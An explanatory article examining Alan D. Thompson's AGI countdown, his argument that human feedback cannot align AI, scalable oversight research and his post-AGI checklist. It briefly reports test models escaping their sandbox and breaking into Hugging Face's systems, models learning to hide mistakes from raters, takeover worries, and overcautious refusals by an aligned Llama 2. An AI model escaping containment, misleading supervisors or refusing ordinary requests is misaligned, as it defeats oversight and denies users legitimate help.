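# Alan D. Thompson's views on AI safety, alignment, regulation and a post-AGI future

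## Who is Alan D. Thompson, and how close does Thompson think AGI is?

Alan D. Thompson is an Australian commentator and consultant on artificial intelligence. He runs the website LifeArchitect.ai and writes a subscription newsletter called The Memo. He also publishes a percentage estimate of how close the world is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he usually means a machine that performs at the level of an average human, including on physical tasks. The estimate has been 99% since September 2026.

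Thompson came to AI from the study of human intelligence. He earned a degree in computer science and psychology, worked for about a decade with gifted children and their families, and chaired the gifted families committee of Mensa International, a society for people with very high IQ scores. He left Mensa in 2020 and turned to AI. That year, OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model (a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a passage).

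Thompson's best-known early project was Leta, a series of filmed conversations with GPT-3 speaking through a humanlike avatar. *The GPT-3 Leta video series* explains that he typed his side of the conversation to the model, sent the text of its answers to Synthesia, a company that generates talking avatars, and then asked the same questions again on camera. The first conversation took place on 8 April 2021, about nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. He later built the Models Table, a public database that now covers more than 500 language models, and wrote long analyses of the data used to train them.

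Thompson's databases, videos and talks are public, but his influence is harder to establish because the evidence for it is mostly his own word. He writes at the top of his AGI page that his work "guides official AI policy" for Microsoft, Harvard, MIT, the UN and the G7. Further down the page, he describes the G7 connection only as a reference to one of his reports in a G7 document, which is much less than guiding policy. He also says that most Fortune 500 companies subscribe to The Memo and that many of his consulting clients forbid him to name them, so outsiders cannot check the list. The Northern Territory government's business events page, OBM's *Dr Alan D Thompson*, confirms a speaking engagement, but its biography largely repeats his own wording. The host of the podcast AI and You calls The Memo "highly useful" and credits Leta and a sister project with over a million views. Thompson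 claims more than five million for Leta alone, though the two figures may date from different years.

### Alignment, RLHF and base models

Readers need three technical terms to follow Thompson's views on safety. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and respect their interests. It is difficult because of how developers build language models. They first train a network to predict the next fragment of text across much of the written internet, adjusting its internal numbers after each guess. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions as if completing an exam paper. Developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The original GPT-3 was a base model, and Thompson (2021) records in *Leta AI Series Archive* that he wrote a custom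 prompt to set up the conversation for the later Leta episodes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to turn a base model into an assistant. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The weakness of this method is that it rewards answers raters like, even if they are false. Thompson thinks human feedback cannot align AI at all.

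### How the countdown works

In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson (2020–2026) keeps a log of dated entries. Some give a percentage for progress towards AGI, while others have only the label INFO, for news that he thinks relevant but that does not change the percentage. He publishes no formula, weights or sub-scores. He judges whether each new result closes part of the remaining gap, and raises the percentage if it does. The 2017 entry for Google's Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, puts it at 20%. It rose from 42% to 48% with GPT-4 in March 2023, and from 84% to 88% with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in December 2024.

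From 2025 robots did most of the work:

| Month | Reading | Entry at which the figure rose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 92% | Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's robot-control model |
| April 2025 | 94% | 1X's humanoid NEO working autonomously in a home |
| September 2025 | 95% | Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
| November 2025 | 96% | Google's Nested Learning, a design for models that go on learning after training |
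| January 2026 | 97% | A plan to run Gemini Robotics models on Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid |
| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, which controls whole humanoids |
| September 2026 | 99% | Figure's Helix 2.5, which worked in 30 unfamiliar homes |

Thompson left his count toward AGI at 94% in July 2025, when language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because he wanted progress on ordinary human abilities. The rise to 97% is odder, since it seems to have come with an announcement of two companies' goals.

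Thompson is withholding the last 1% until AI can do multi-step physical assembly, for which his shorthand is IKEA furniture. In September 2026 he required "average-human reliability", but in October he wrote that a single demonstration would be enough, which is a much lower bar. The evidence he logs is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, assembled three IKEA items with deliberate mistakes and asked models to find the errors from photographs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80%. But when the same model controlled robot arms in another set of tests, it managed insertions at millimetre tolerance only 10% of the time, and assembling flat-pack furniture largely consists of inserting dowels into holes. In November Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and sorted car parts into kits with 96% success. Thompson noted that it had not assembled anything with fasteners.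 As of his update of 11 November 2026, the count remained at 99%.

Thompson's records are not always consistent. A table on the page marks IKEA assembly as achieved in 2026, while the log lists it as open. The table also marks the sense of touch, including temperature and texture, as achieved from 2025, but a November 2026 log entry lists temperature and texture as unsolved. The coffee test is a bigger problem. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it as a test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes coffee. Thompson had placed this milestone at around 80%. His count passed 80% in September 2024, yet his table marks the test as failed until 2026. He declared it fulfilled "at scale" when writing about Helix 2.5, which tidied toys, folded towels and made beds,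 and succeeded 56% of the time under all-or-nothing grading.

However, Thompson has not revised his earlier percentages. The March 2025 version of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* gives the same milestones the same percentages as the current version, although he has since deleted a note about a 2023 rumour and added an entry on artificial smell. He has also not rushed to 100%. In early 2025 he wrote that the count would reach 100% as soon as multimodal models and humanoid bodies came together. They since have, but his count is still one percentage point short. He has also recorded several public declarations that AGI is already here, including one by Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term, but has not changed the count for any of them.

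Readers have tried to use the log to forecast AGI. In June 2023 Dennis Xiloj gave the milestones to GPT-4, which predicted AGI on 18 July 2025. The count stood at 94% that day. Xiloj's second attempt, in December 2023, moved the date forward to 26 January 2025, when the count was 88%. Two other readers came closer with July and October 2026, when it was 98% and 99%. Thompson posted these forecasts without presenting any as his own. They all extrapolate from Thompson's past judgements, which is a weakness because the pace of those judgements changed. The count rose 44 points in the two years to March 2025 and seven in the next twenty months.

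### Average human, or any human?

Thompson gives more than one definition of AGI on the page. One is a machine at the level of the average, or median, human. Another is a machine that understands the world "as well as—or better than—any human, in practically every field". The second sets a much higher bar, because the machine would have to match the best surgeon at surgery and the best translator at translation. Such a machine would already meet Thompson's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine at the level of an expert human in practically any field. Read literally, the second definition makes AGI at least as hard to reach as ASI.

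In a December 2023 log entry, Thompson puts average humans at 34.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and experts at 89.8%. He labels the average score AGI and the expert score ASI. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so whether it had reached human level on this test depends on whether it is compared with average people or experts.

In practice, the countdown mostly measures AI against the median human. Thompson describes this person as a 30-year-old woman in India who speaks two languages, has an IQ of about 100, scores around 1050 out of 1600 on the SAT, and can assemble IKEA furniture but cannot build a house. The SAT score is a loose fit, because it is the median among people who take an American college entrance exam, which most people never do. Thompson has also given points for feats well above the median, such as the silver-medal mathematics of Google DeepMind's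 AlphaProof in 2024. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that every "better than the average human" definition rests on three unstated choices (which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions) and that these largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. Thompson states some of his choices, which most people who announce AGI have not done.

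### A rival measure

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, is the most direct competitor to Thompson's countdown. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Thompson's countdown was at 48% for GPT-4 and 88% for o3, which he treats as comparable to GPT-5. He replied to the paper within the month, under the heading "AGI expert critique".

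Thompson's main complaint is that the paper describes ASI rather than AGI. A score of 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and he considers such a person an expert. He says the paper moves the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* has since made a similar charge against critics of AGI claims. The complaint has some merit, since the paper does use the phrase "highly proficient" and few average people would score 100%. But Hendrycks and colleagues expressly exclude a superhuman sum of everything educated people know, and many of their tests cover basic abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which includes tasks such as recalling the gist of a story, and lowering the standard from an educated person to an average one would not have changed that.

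Thompson also attacks the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, on which the ten abilities are based. He calls it highly controversial and points out that one of the paper's authors, Kevin McGrew, regards general intelligence as a statistical artefact. The theory does have critics, some of whom the paper cites, but the score only adds up ten separate results, so it does not obviously need a single general factor to exist. His charge that the author list is biased, because it includes "a long-time AI critic from NYU", is weaker. The only NYU author is Gary Marcus, one of 33. Marcus is a sceptic, and in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argue that doing well on individual tasks is different from general intelligence. But his scepticism has no bearing on whether the tests are sound. If interests matter, Thompson has them too, since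 he sells advice on AI's advance and alone sets, scores and revises the countdown.

The main disagreement is over whether general intelligence must include physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Thompson answers that an intelligence which cannot act on the physical world is not general. A reader had earlier objected to his view by citing Stephen Hawking, who kept his intelligence after losing the use of his body. Thompson replied that intelligence includes coping with new situations, some of which are physical, that Hawking first had two decades of full bodily experience, and that IQ tests for children involve handling blocks. The first reply is a fair argument for including physical tasks. The second concerns how a human mind develops, and a machine may develop intelligence differently.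 The physical requirement does work against Thompson's own optimism, since without it his count would presumably be finished or nearly so.

The paper warns that a system could score 90% in total and still be crippled by having no lasting memory, so it recommends reporting the whole profile. The same warning applies to Thompson's countdown, which has no profile to report.

### Has AGI already arrived?

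When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association that runs a conference and a journal on AGI, examined these statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had defined AGI or given a test for it, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and noted that nobody had yet tried Astra directly on some of them.

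Some of the results are remarkable by Thompson's own median standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on puzzle environments that a player must work out without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on how much of its earlier reasoning the set-up let it keep. ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. An entry in Thompson's log partly answers Walsh. Also in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which nine ordinary people averaged 83.7%, and Thompson knows of no other public text-only test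 on which average humans still win. But a model can still fail at tasks that nobody has yet made into a benchmark.

The AGI Society argues that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, published within days of the AGI claims, cannot count as Astra's work because it came from a stronger internal model. Thompson, by contrast, writes that capabilities shown across different systems are enough for the final 1% of his countdown. Yet his definition of AGI refers to "a machine". A robot that feels pressure, another that folds towels and a language model that reads the assembly manual are not one machine that does all three. On a strict reading, 100% on the countdown would mean only that the capabilities of an AGI exist, possibly in separate systems.

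That would still be close enough to make alignment and regulation urgent. At 99%, the systems in question are already on sale, so Thompson's recommendations have to work with current methods and laws, whereas someone who expects AGI in 2060 can leave both problems to later researchers and governments. The pressure also exists whether or not these systems are called AGI. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), describes growing worry that AI is moving faster than society can adjust. That worry increased after OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

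## Why does Thompson think that human feedback cannot align AI?

Thompson (2023), in *AI Alignment*, calls alignment a "super wicked problem" and argues that human feedback cannot solve it. He published this web page in April 2023 and last updated it in April 2025, but most of its evidence concerns chatbots from 2022 and 2023. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment means steering AI towards humanity's "intended (best) goals and interests". It is a super wicked problem, meaning a policy problem that ordinary methods do not solve.
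2. Developers have mostly tackled it by fine-tuning models on human preferences. This is a stopgap, and as a long-term plan it is a "fool's errand".
3. It makes models worse at exams, poetry and conversation.
4. It cannot work on much more capable systems, because "no human is smart enough to guide superintelligence".
5. Asking people to pick the best of several answers is therefore "an inherently flawed process".

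Thompson claims that RLHF harms today's models and that it cannot control superintelligent ones. These claims need separate evidence, because a training method could lower a model's exam scores and still keep a superintelligence safe. Nearly everything Thompson cites concerns harm to existing models, and he supports the claim about superintelligence with a sentence or two of reasoning.

### The "super wicked" problem

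In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used the term "wicked problems" for social problems, such as poverty, that nobody can define cleanly or solve once and for all. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, described a harder class with four further features, taking climate change as their main example. Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, applied the idea to AI five years before Thompson did.

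| Levin and colleagues, on climate change | Thompson, on alignment | Gruetzemacher, on AGI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | There is a significant deadline | Most surveyed experts expected AGI within 100 years |
| Those seeking to end the problem also cause it | The same | Money spent on AI products pays for more AI development |
| Central authority is weak or non-existent | No central authority is dedicated to a solution | No intergovernmental body works on safe AGI |
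| Policies discount the future irrationally | Certain policies "irrationally impede future progress" | People are unlikely to delay benefits now for the sake of the long term |

Thompson's first three features match the originals closely, but the fourth does not. Levin and colleagues use the fourth to mean that people and governments know about a danger and still give too much weight to the present. Their remedy is for society to commit itself to policies that are hard to reverse and grow stricter over time. They compare this to a reformed smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday.

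Thompson probably did not invent his wording, since it circulates in online summaries of the idea, but it changes the meaning. The original complaint is that governments do too little, too late, while in Thompson's version some policies are themselves the obstacle. He does not say what kind of "progress" he means, but if he means progress in AI, the fourth feature becomes an argument against the kind of binding rules that Levin and colleagues recommend.

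Gruetzemacher keeps the original feature but calls it hyperbolic discounting, the economists' term for giving extra weight to the near future. He also treats safe AGI as one of several entangled problems, alongside job losses from automation and the military use of AI. He argues that AI may be harder than climate change in one respect, because cooperating on AI, unlike cooperating on the climate, doesn't benefit everyone.

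The description fits AI reasonably well. The companies trying to align advanced models also build them, and if Thompson's countdown is right, the deadline is very close. But the label adds little to his argument. It explains why a problem is politically hard. Whether a training method can make a model honest is largely a technical question, which might have a good answer even if every government were short-sighted. None of the four features implies anything about human raters. Some philosophers doubt the concept is useful at all. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* describes an article in which Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos ask whether the concept's popularity hinders thinking about the future.

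### Does human feedback make models worse?

Thompson introduces his criticism of RLHF with Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. He writes that fine-tuning on human preferences is likewise "the worst form of alignment (for now)". The comparison undercuts the heading above it, because Churchill was defending democracy as better than anything else people had tried. A method that resembles democracy in this way is the best one available and hardly a fool's errand. Thompson partly accepts this later, when he says that companies apply such safety measures "out of necessity".

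As his most precise evidence, Thompson reports that GPT-4's performance on the Advanced Placement (AP) microeconomics exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, fell by 14.7% after RLHF. The figure comes from an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares the base model with the finished one on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Thompson's 14.7% is roughly that drop as a share of the original score.

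The fall in microeconomics was also the largest among the 28 exams. The average score rose slightly, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Fifteen scores fell and thirteen rose, and the rise in AP Chemistry, from 58.3% to 71.7%, was as large as the fall in microeconomics. Thompson is right that several scores fell notably, including calculus, which lost nearly nine points. But OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's capability, whereas a reader who saw only Thompson's example would conclude that RLHF had damaged the model. Some of the changes are probably due to chance. The AMC 10, a math contest, has 25 questions, so its drop from 28% to 24% is a difference of one answer.

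OpenAI left the free-response questions out of the test because base models are bad at following instructions, which would have made the comparison unfair. For most users, though, following instructions is a large part of what makes a model useful. The exam figures therefore measure RLHF's drawbacks but leave out most of its intended benefits.

#### LIMA

Thompson's next piece of evidence is a study from Meta AI and several universities. He quotes its abstract but replaces the model's name with his own bracketed phrase, "models trained with less or no alignment". People judged the model's answers to be as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

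In fact there was one model, and its makers did align it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of requests and good answers. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote 200 themselves in the style of a helpful assistant. Thirteen of the requests were toxic or malicious, which the team answered with full or partial refusals and an explanation. It is therefore wrong to say the model had "no alignment", though "less alignment" is fair if it refers to the number of examples and the absence of RLHF. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise presents LIMA as a leaner kind of fine-tuning.

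The results are also less favourable to Thompson's case than they look in his quotation. People judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, so they preferred GPT-4's the other 57%. They also preferred the answers of Anthropic's Claude, which had learned from AI feedback, in 54% of cases. The study cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because the rival models differed from LIMA in size, data and much else. Isolating it would require training the same base model with and without RLHF.

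Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive requests, and it responded safely to 80% of them. But it responded safely to only six of the ten requests with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. Thompson does not mention these results, although they bear more directly on alignment than the preference scores do.

This study is also awkward evidence for Thompson to use, because its main result comes from crowd workers choosing the better of two answers, the procedure he calls inherently flawed. If human preferences are good enough to show that LIMA rivals GPT-4, they are good enough to train on, at least for requests like those in the study, such as planning a trip.

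LIMA does support the claim that this training may be shallow. Zhou and colleagues propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge from its initial training on text, and that alignment merely teaches it which style to use with users. If so, companies may not need millions of ratings to get a pleasant assistant, and a pleasant manner would reveal little about what the model can do.

#### Refusals, rhymes and raters

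Thompson writes that Meta released two versions of its Llama 2 model, "one uncensored, and the other 'aligned'", and that the results are "horrifying". He refers to a comparison in *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023), a post from Ollama, whose software runs models on users' own computers. The aligned version does behave absurdly, declining to give a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo" because extremely spicy condiments are unsafe, and to identify the opening of Genesis because a reference to a religious text might offend someone.

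But Ollama credits the uncensored version to George Sung and Jarrad Hope, not Meta. They also fine-tuned the model, using a dataset of conversations and a recipe by the engineer Eric Hartford. So the comparison is between two kinds of fine-tuning on five questions, and the uncensored model did not give the better answer to all five. When asked how to make Tylenol, it suggested mixing "paracetamol or acetaminophen", two names for the same drug, with aspirin, caffeine and an antihistamine. Tylenol is simply acetaminophen. A refusal would have been better than this answer, though less helpful than a correct one.

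Models of that generation refused too many requests, and Thompson has good reason to call ChatGPT's stock apologies "a blight on the landscape of dialogue". But these refusals came from what the developers asked for or rewarded, and they don't show that human feedback is hopeless. Anyone can see that refusing a mayonnaise recipe is silly, so a rater told to penalise such refusals could easily do it.

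His poetry example is more interesting, though the evidence for it is a Reddit comment from January 2023. The commenter argued that most people can tell whether a poem rhymes but few can judge unrhymed verse, so raters preferred rhyming poems and ChatGPT learned to rhyme almost regardless of the request. This is only a hypothesis about one model, but the mechanism is plausible and connects to Thompson's larger claim that raters reward the qualities they can recognise and the model drifts towards those qualities.

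Finally, Thompson says that the people who give this feedback come "from parts of Africa" and earn around a dollar an hour. He bases this on a single report from May 2023, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry's raters. Even where the claim is true, it is an objection to how companies hire and pay. Low wages are a labour problem and may well lead to careless ratings, but a company could fix both by hiring specialists and paying them properly. This would not address his objection that no human is smart enough.

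### Align with what?

In one heading, Thompson asks one of the hardest questions in the field: "Align with what?" As examples, he lists the 23 rules that DeepMind gave its experimental chatbot Sparrow and reproduces leaked instructions for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and for ChatGPT. Sparrow's rules forbid stereotypes, medical advice and claims to have feelings, the last of which matters to Thompson's views on AI consciousness. The ChatGPT instructions ban summaries of more than 80 words, which Thompson suggests may explain why users found the model lazy.

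These examples show how arbitrary some safety rules are, but they come from different methods. DeepMind trained Sparrow with human judgements. The DALL-E and ChatGPT instructions are system prompts, text that the developer puts before a conversation and can change without retraining the model. A badly written system prompt is therefore not evidence against human feedback.

Thompson also doesn't say what the rules ought to be. One of Sparrow's rules forbids statements that "could be considered harmful", which leaves open who decides what is harmful. Thompson's definition of alignment has a similar gap. It refers to humanity's "intended (best)" goals, as if the two were the same, but people often intend things that are bad for themselves or others. If AI should follow what people intend, their stated preferences are relevant evidence, though imperfect. If it should pursue what is best, somebody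 has to decide what that is, and Thompson doesn't say how.

The closest he comes to an answer is a poem at the end, adapted from Kahlil Gibran's "On Children". According to the poem, readers may shape an AI's code "but not their essence" and should not try to make AIs just like themselves. This is sensible advice for parents because children are born with human needs and sympathies, but nobody has shown that AIs start with them too. The poem is also in tension with the definition at the top, since steering a system towards humanity's goals is a way of shaping it.

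### Supervising a machine that knows more than its supervisor

Thompson's most important claim about alignment is that "no human is smart enough to guide superintelligence". But ASI in his sense only matches human experts, so they could judge its work, each in their own subject, although this would be slow and take a great many of them. The claim is much more convincing if superintelligence means AI that far exceeds every human, as it does for most other writers.

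Even then, people may be able to supervise a system more intelligent than they are, because judging an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, someone who could not have found a proof may be able to check it, or have a computer check it, and a patient who knows no pharmacology can tell whether a drug has relieved a headache.

Human feedback is less reliable when work is hard to check as well as hard to do. A large program may contain a hidden security flaw, and the effects of an economic plan may take ten years to appear. A rater who can't evaluate such work will reward whatever looks right, and training on those ratings could make the model's mistakes harder to spot. If the Reddit commenter was correct, ChatGPT's rhymes were a harmless example of this effect.

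So the core of Thompson's argument is sound, and many safety researchers share it. Unlike Thompson, they treat it as the starting point of a field called scalable oversight, which looks for ways to let people supervise systems more capable than they are. One approach breaks a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Another trains a second AI to point out faults in the first one's work. In a third, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, on the theory that an equally capable opponent can expose a lie the judge would have missed.

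Each of these ideas could fail. A flaw may lie in how the pieces fit together, and two AIs may miss the same error. Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a clever falsehood. Researchers can study such failures before superintelligence exists by using a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superintelligence. They train the large model on the small one's labels, which are often wrong, then compare its answers with the known correct ones. The large model has sometimes outperformed the small one, though it does less well than it would with correct labels. This is mildly encouraging, but the experiments test whether a model can infer what the labels were meant to capture, not how it would behave if it had an incentive to mislead its supervisor.

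Thompson notes in one sentence that developers are exploring alternatives such as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Anthropic demonstrated in 2022. In that method, people write a list of principles, and an AI model instead of human raters decides which of two answers better fits the principles. This is faster and cheaper than hiring raters, and an AI judge can be quite reliable on ordinary requests. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat their comparisons, its choices matched the crowd workers' 78% of the time, close to the 82% agreement among the workers.

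However, the only reason to trust the AI judge in that study is that it agrees with people. Once the work is too difficult for people to assess, there is no human verdict to compare with the judge's. People would also still have written the principles, and somebody would still have to check whether the judge applied them properly. AI feedback may be part of a solution, but Thompson's argument against human feedback applies to it too.

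If scalable oversight succeeds, it will not matter much that no unaided human can guide a superintelligence, because nobody will have to do it without help. If scalable oversight fails, that seems like a strong reason not to build a superintelligence. Thompson draws neither conclusion on his alignment page.

### Hinton's paint job

Thompson opens the page with a February 2025 quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, who calls RLHF "a pile of crap". Hinton compares a language model to a rusty car full of holes, and RLHF to a paint job that makes the car easier to sell. He objects that developers are patching one bug at a time in software that has an enormous number of them, and that the result is "very easy to undo", whereas Thompson objects that the raters lack intelligence.

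Thompson's other evidence supports Hinton's complaint better than Thompson's own. A thousand examples were enough to turn LIMA from a base model into a presentable assistant, and Hinton remarks on how few examples it takes to make a model's behaviour look different. Sung and Hope needed only Meta's published model and a dataset to make a Llama 2 that answers requests Meta's version refuses. Both cases suggest that the good behaviour is superficial. But that is an argument for something deeper than RLHF, which an uncensored model also lacks, so the underlying flaws remain.

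Hinton wants developers to build AI with "some kind of guarantees", as he thinks they should with any software, but he is not optimistic about getting them. According to Fortune (2024), he told 60 Minutes in 2023, "I can't see a path that guarantees safety", and he worries that machines will become more intelligent than people and decide to take over. By the end of 2025, he was proposing a different approach, giving AI maternal instincts, according to Zhao (2025) in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Such instincts would be a firmer foundation than a list of forbidden topics if developers knew how to create them. Developers would also need a way to distinguish a machine that cares about people from one that has learned to look as if it does, and human ratings alone cannot provide one.

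## What future does Thompson expect after AGI, and what place would AI systems have in it?

Thompson doubts that human feedback can control a superintelligence, but he expects superintelligence to resolve most illnesses, make jobs optional and end crime. Thompson (2024) sets out this future as a checklist of 50 milestones in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, which he published in November 2024 and last updated on 14 November 2026. Earlier in 2024 he issued a declaration that AI systems may be conscious, along with a bill of rights for them. The two visions are hard to reconcile, because AI ends up doing nearly all the world's work on the checklist, while the bill of rights entitles it to pursue its own interests.

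### Fifty milestones

Items 1 to 21 are about discovery and medicine. They include a new element for the periodic table, a new type of energy, 100 million operations by AI surgeons without human help, and an end to most mental disorders. Items 22 to 32 are about money and government. Thompson expects AI to run a company worth a trillion US dollars and some country to introduce a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone that does not depend on work). He also expects jobs to become "optional for practically all humans", AI to become the main government of a region and then of a country, and crime and borders to disappear. In items 33 to 50, a billion humanoid robots work in homes, people communicate "telepathically" through brain interfaces, and humanity colonises another planet. The last item is a rise in life satisfaction from 4/10 to 10/10 for most people.

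In an opening letter, Thompson connects his optimism to his work with gifted children. He was fascinated by the qualities that accompany high intelligence, including "increased moral sensitivity", and he complains that most of humanity shrinks away from intelligence. He now expects a "brief period of turmoil" and then an "unimaginably utopic world". He writes that technology "won't be the limiting factor" and pictures leaders protesting as the world changes around them. The letter contains no evidence that a machine would share a gifted child's moral sensitivity. If technology is not the limiting factor, better AI will not bring about these milestones by itself, so progress in AI is a poor guide to how near many of them are.

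Thompson is also unclear about when superintelligence begins. His formal definition requires only the level of a human expert, but in the letter ASI "surpasses" the most gifted human minds. He also says a model is probably an ASI system if it scores above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and above 90% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed both thresholds in February 2026, when his countdown to AGI stood at 97%. By his own measures, then, an early form of superintelligence arrived before a machine with the abilities of an average person. The tests ignore the physical tasks that are holding back the countdown, which explains the order. But experts "in practically any field" include surgeons and electricians, whose work is partly physical, so his definition of superintelligence should cover those tasks too.

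### How Thompson logs the evidence

In *The Memo* of 10 May 2026, Thompson (2026) put the checklist at 0/50, with "no expected movement until post-AGI". Ten days later he marked two items as achieved, with AGI still at 97%. He explained in a special edition that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians widely believed that this number could grow only barely faster than *n*, and that a rescaled square grid was essentially the best arrangement. The model constructed arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero, which beat the grid when *n* is large enough. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Thompson counted this result twice, as the first major new proof and as the first resolution of a major conjecture. He then stopped tracking mathematics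 on the checklist.

Thompson still gave the total as 2/50 in August, and his log lists no further achievements up to mid-November. It lists partial progress on 36 other items, which leaves 12 with none. The only evidence for one of the 36, a basic income for a whole region, is a report in which Thompson himself recommends something similar.

His bar for partial progress is very low. He explained in August 2026 that it includes funded programmes and "enabling work", and elsewhere that it does not mean an item is close to completion. In November 2025 the US president signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which tells the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science. Thompson logged this as progress on 20 items. Eight of them have no other entry, including the terraforming of another planet and the end of traditional economics. Many other entries are almost as far from the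 milestones they support:

| Milestone | An entry that Thompson logs as progress |
|---|---|
| 100 million surgeries by AI with no human assistance | One brain operation on a mouse, with a vet approving every irreversible step |
| An AI-run company worth US$1 billion | A Stockholm café under an AI manager, with sales of about US$5,700 in two weeks |
| A country with a basic income for all | A South Korean official's proposal for a "national dividend" |
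| Jobs optional for practically everyone | Job cuts at Microsoft and Meta |
| A ban on human drivers | GPT-6 Astra steering a car round a 134.7-metre course in 5 minutes 22 seconds, slower than walking pace |
| A colony on another planet | The detection of planet candidates 116 and 218 light-years away |

The job cuts fit the idea of optional jobs least well. A job is optional if its holder can give it up and still live well, but someone laid off by Meta has only lost a salary. The South Korean entry comes closer. Thompson reported in May that the official wanted to return excess tax revenue from the AI boom to all citizens, but this was only a proposal, so it gave them no money.

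Thompson does correct the log. In November 2026 he entered the discovery of a Maya site in Mexico under item 6, "First new discovery". A team of 48 AI agents had searched about 1,200 square kilometres of laser-scanned jungle overnight and picked out a plaza, an oval pyramid and what may be a reservoir. They then checked the literature and drafted a report to Mexico's archaeology institute, which replied that it did not know the site. Thompson withdrew the claim on 11 November because archaeologists had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper. The agents had missed the paper, and the institute had not yet added the site to its register. He left the original entry in place with a warning above it, which is better than deleting it. But he had logged the find before anyone verified it in the field, and withdrawing it did not affect the checklist, because item 6 has dozens of other entries. He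 was less strict about Medvi, a telehealth company that he logged as nearly run by AI. After the New York Times corrected its story on the company, he noted the correction and added that "the facts remain".

### Ability, choice and physics

The checklist is most informative on items that depend mainly on what AI can do, rather than on new laws or changes in people's habits. In August 2026, for example, Thompson logged an experiment in which Claude models designed small proteins that bind to disease targets, an early step in making drugs. Two outside laboratories built 1,320 of the designs and confirmed that 354 worked, about double the usual success rate.

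Most of the items on money and government depend on political decisions as well as technology. AI could make a basic income affordable, but a legislature would still have to enact it, and the owners of the machines might lobby against it. Banning human drivers or abolishing borders would also require legislation. Thompson logs a study by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran as progress towards government by AI. GPT-5 followed the law in every case they gave it, while human judges did so 52% of the time. This is impressive evidence of legal skill, but judges have authority because a constitution grants it and other people can appoint, overrule or remove them. Even a flawless judge would not settle who should write the laws, and some voters may prefer a government they can dismiss, even if it governs less well.

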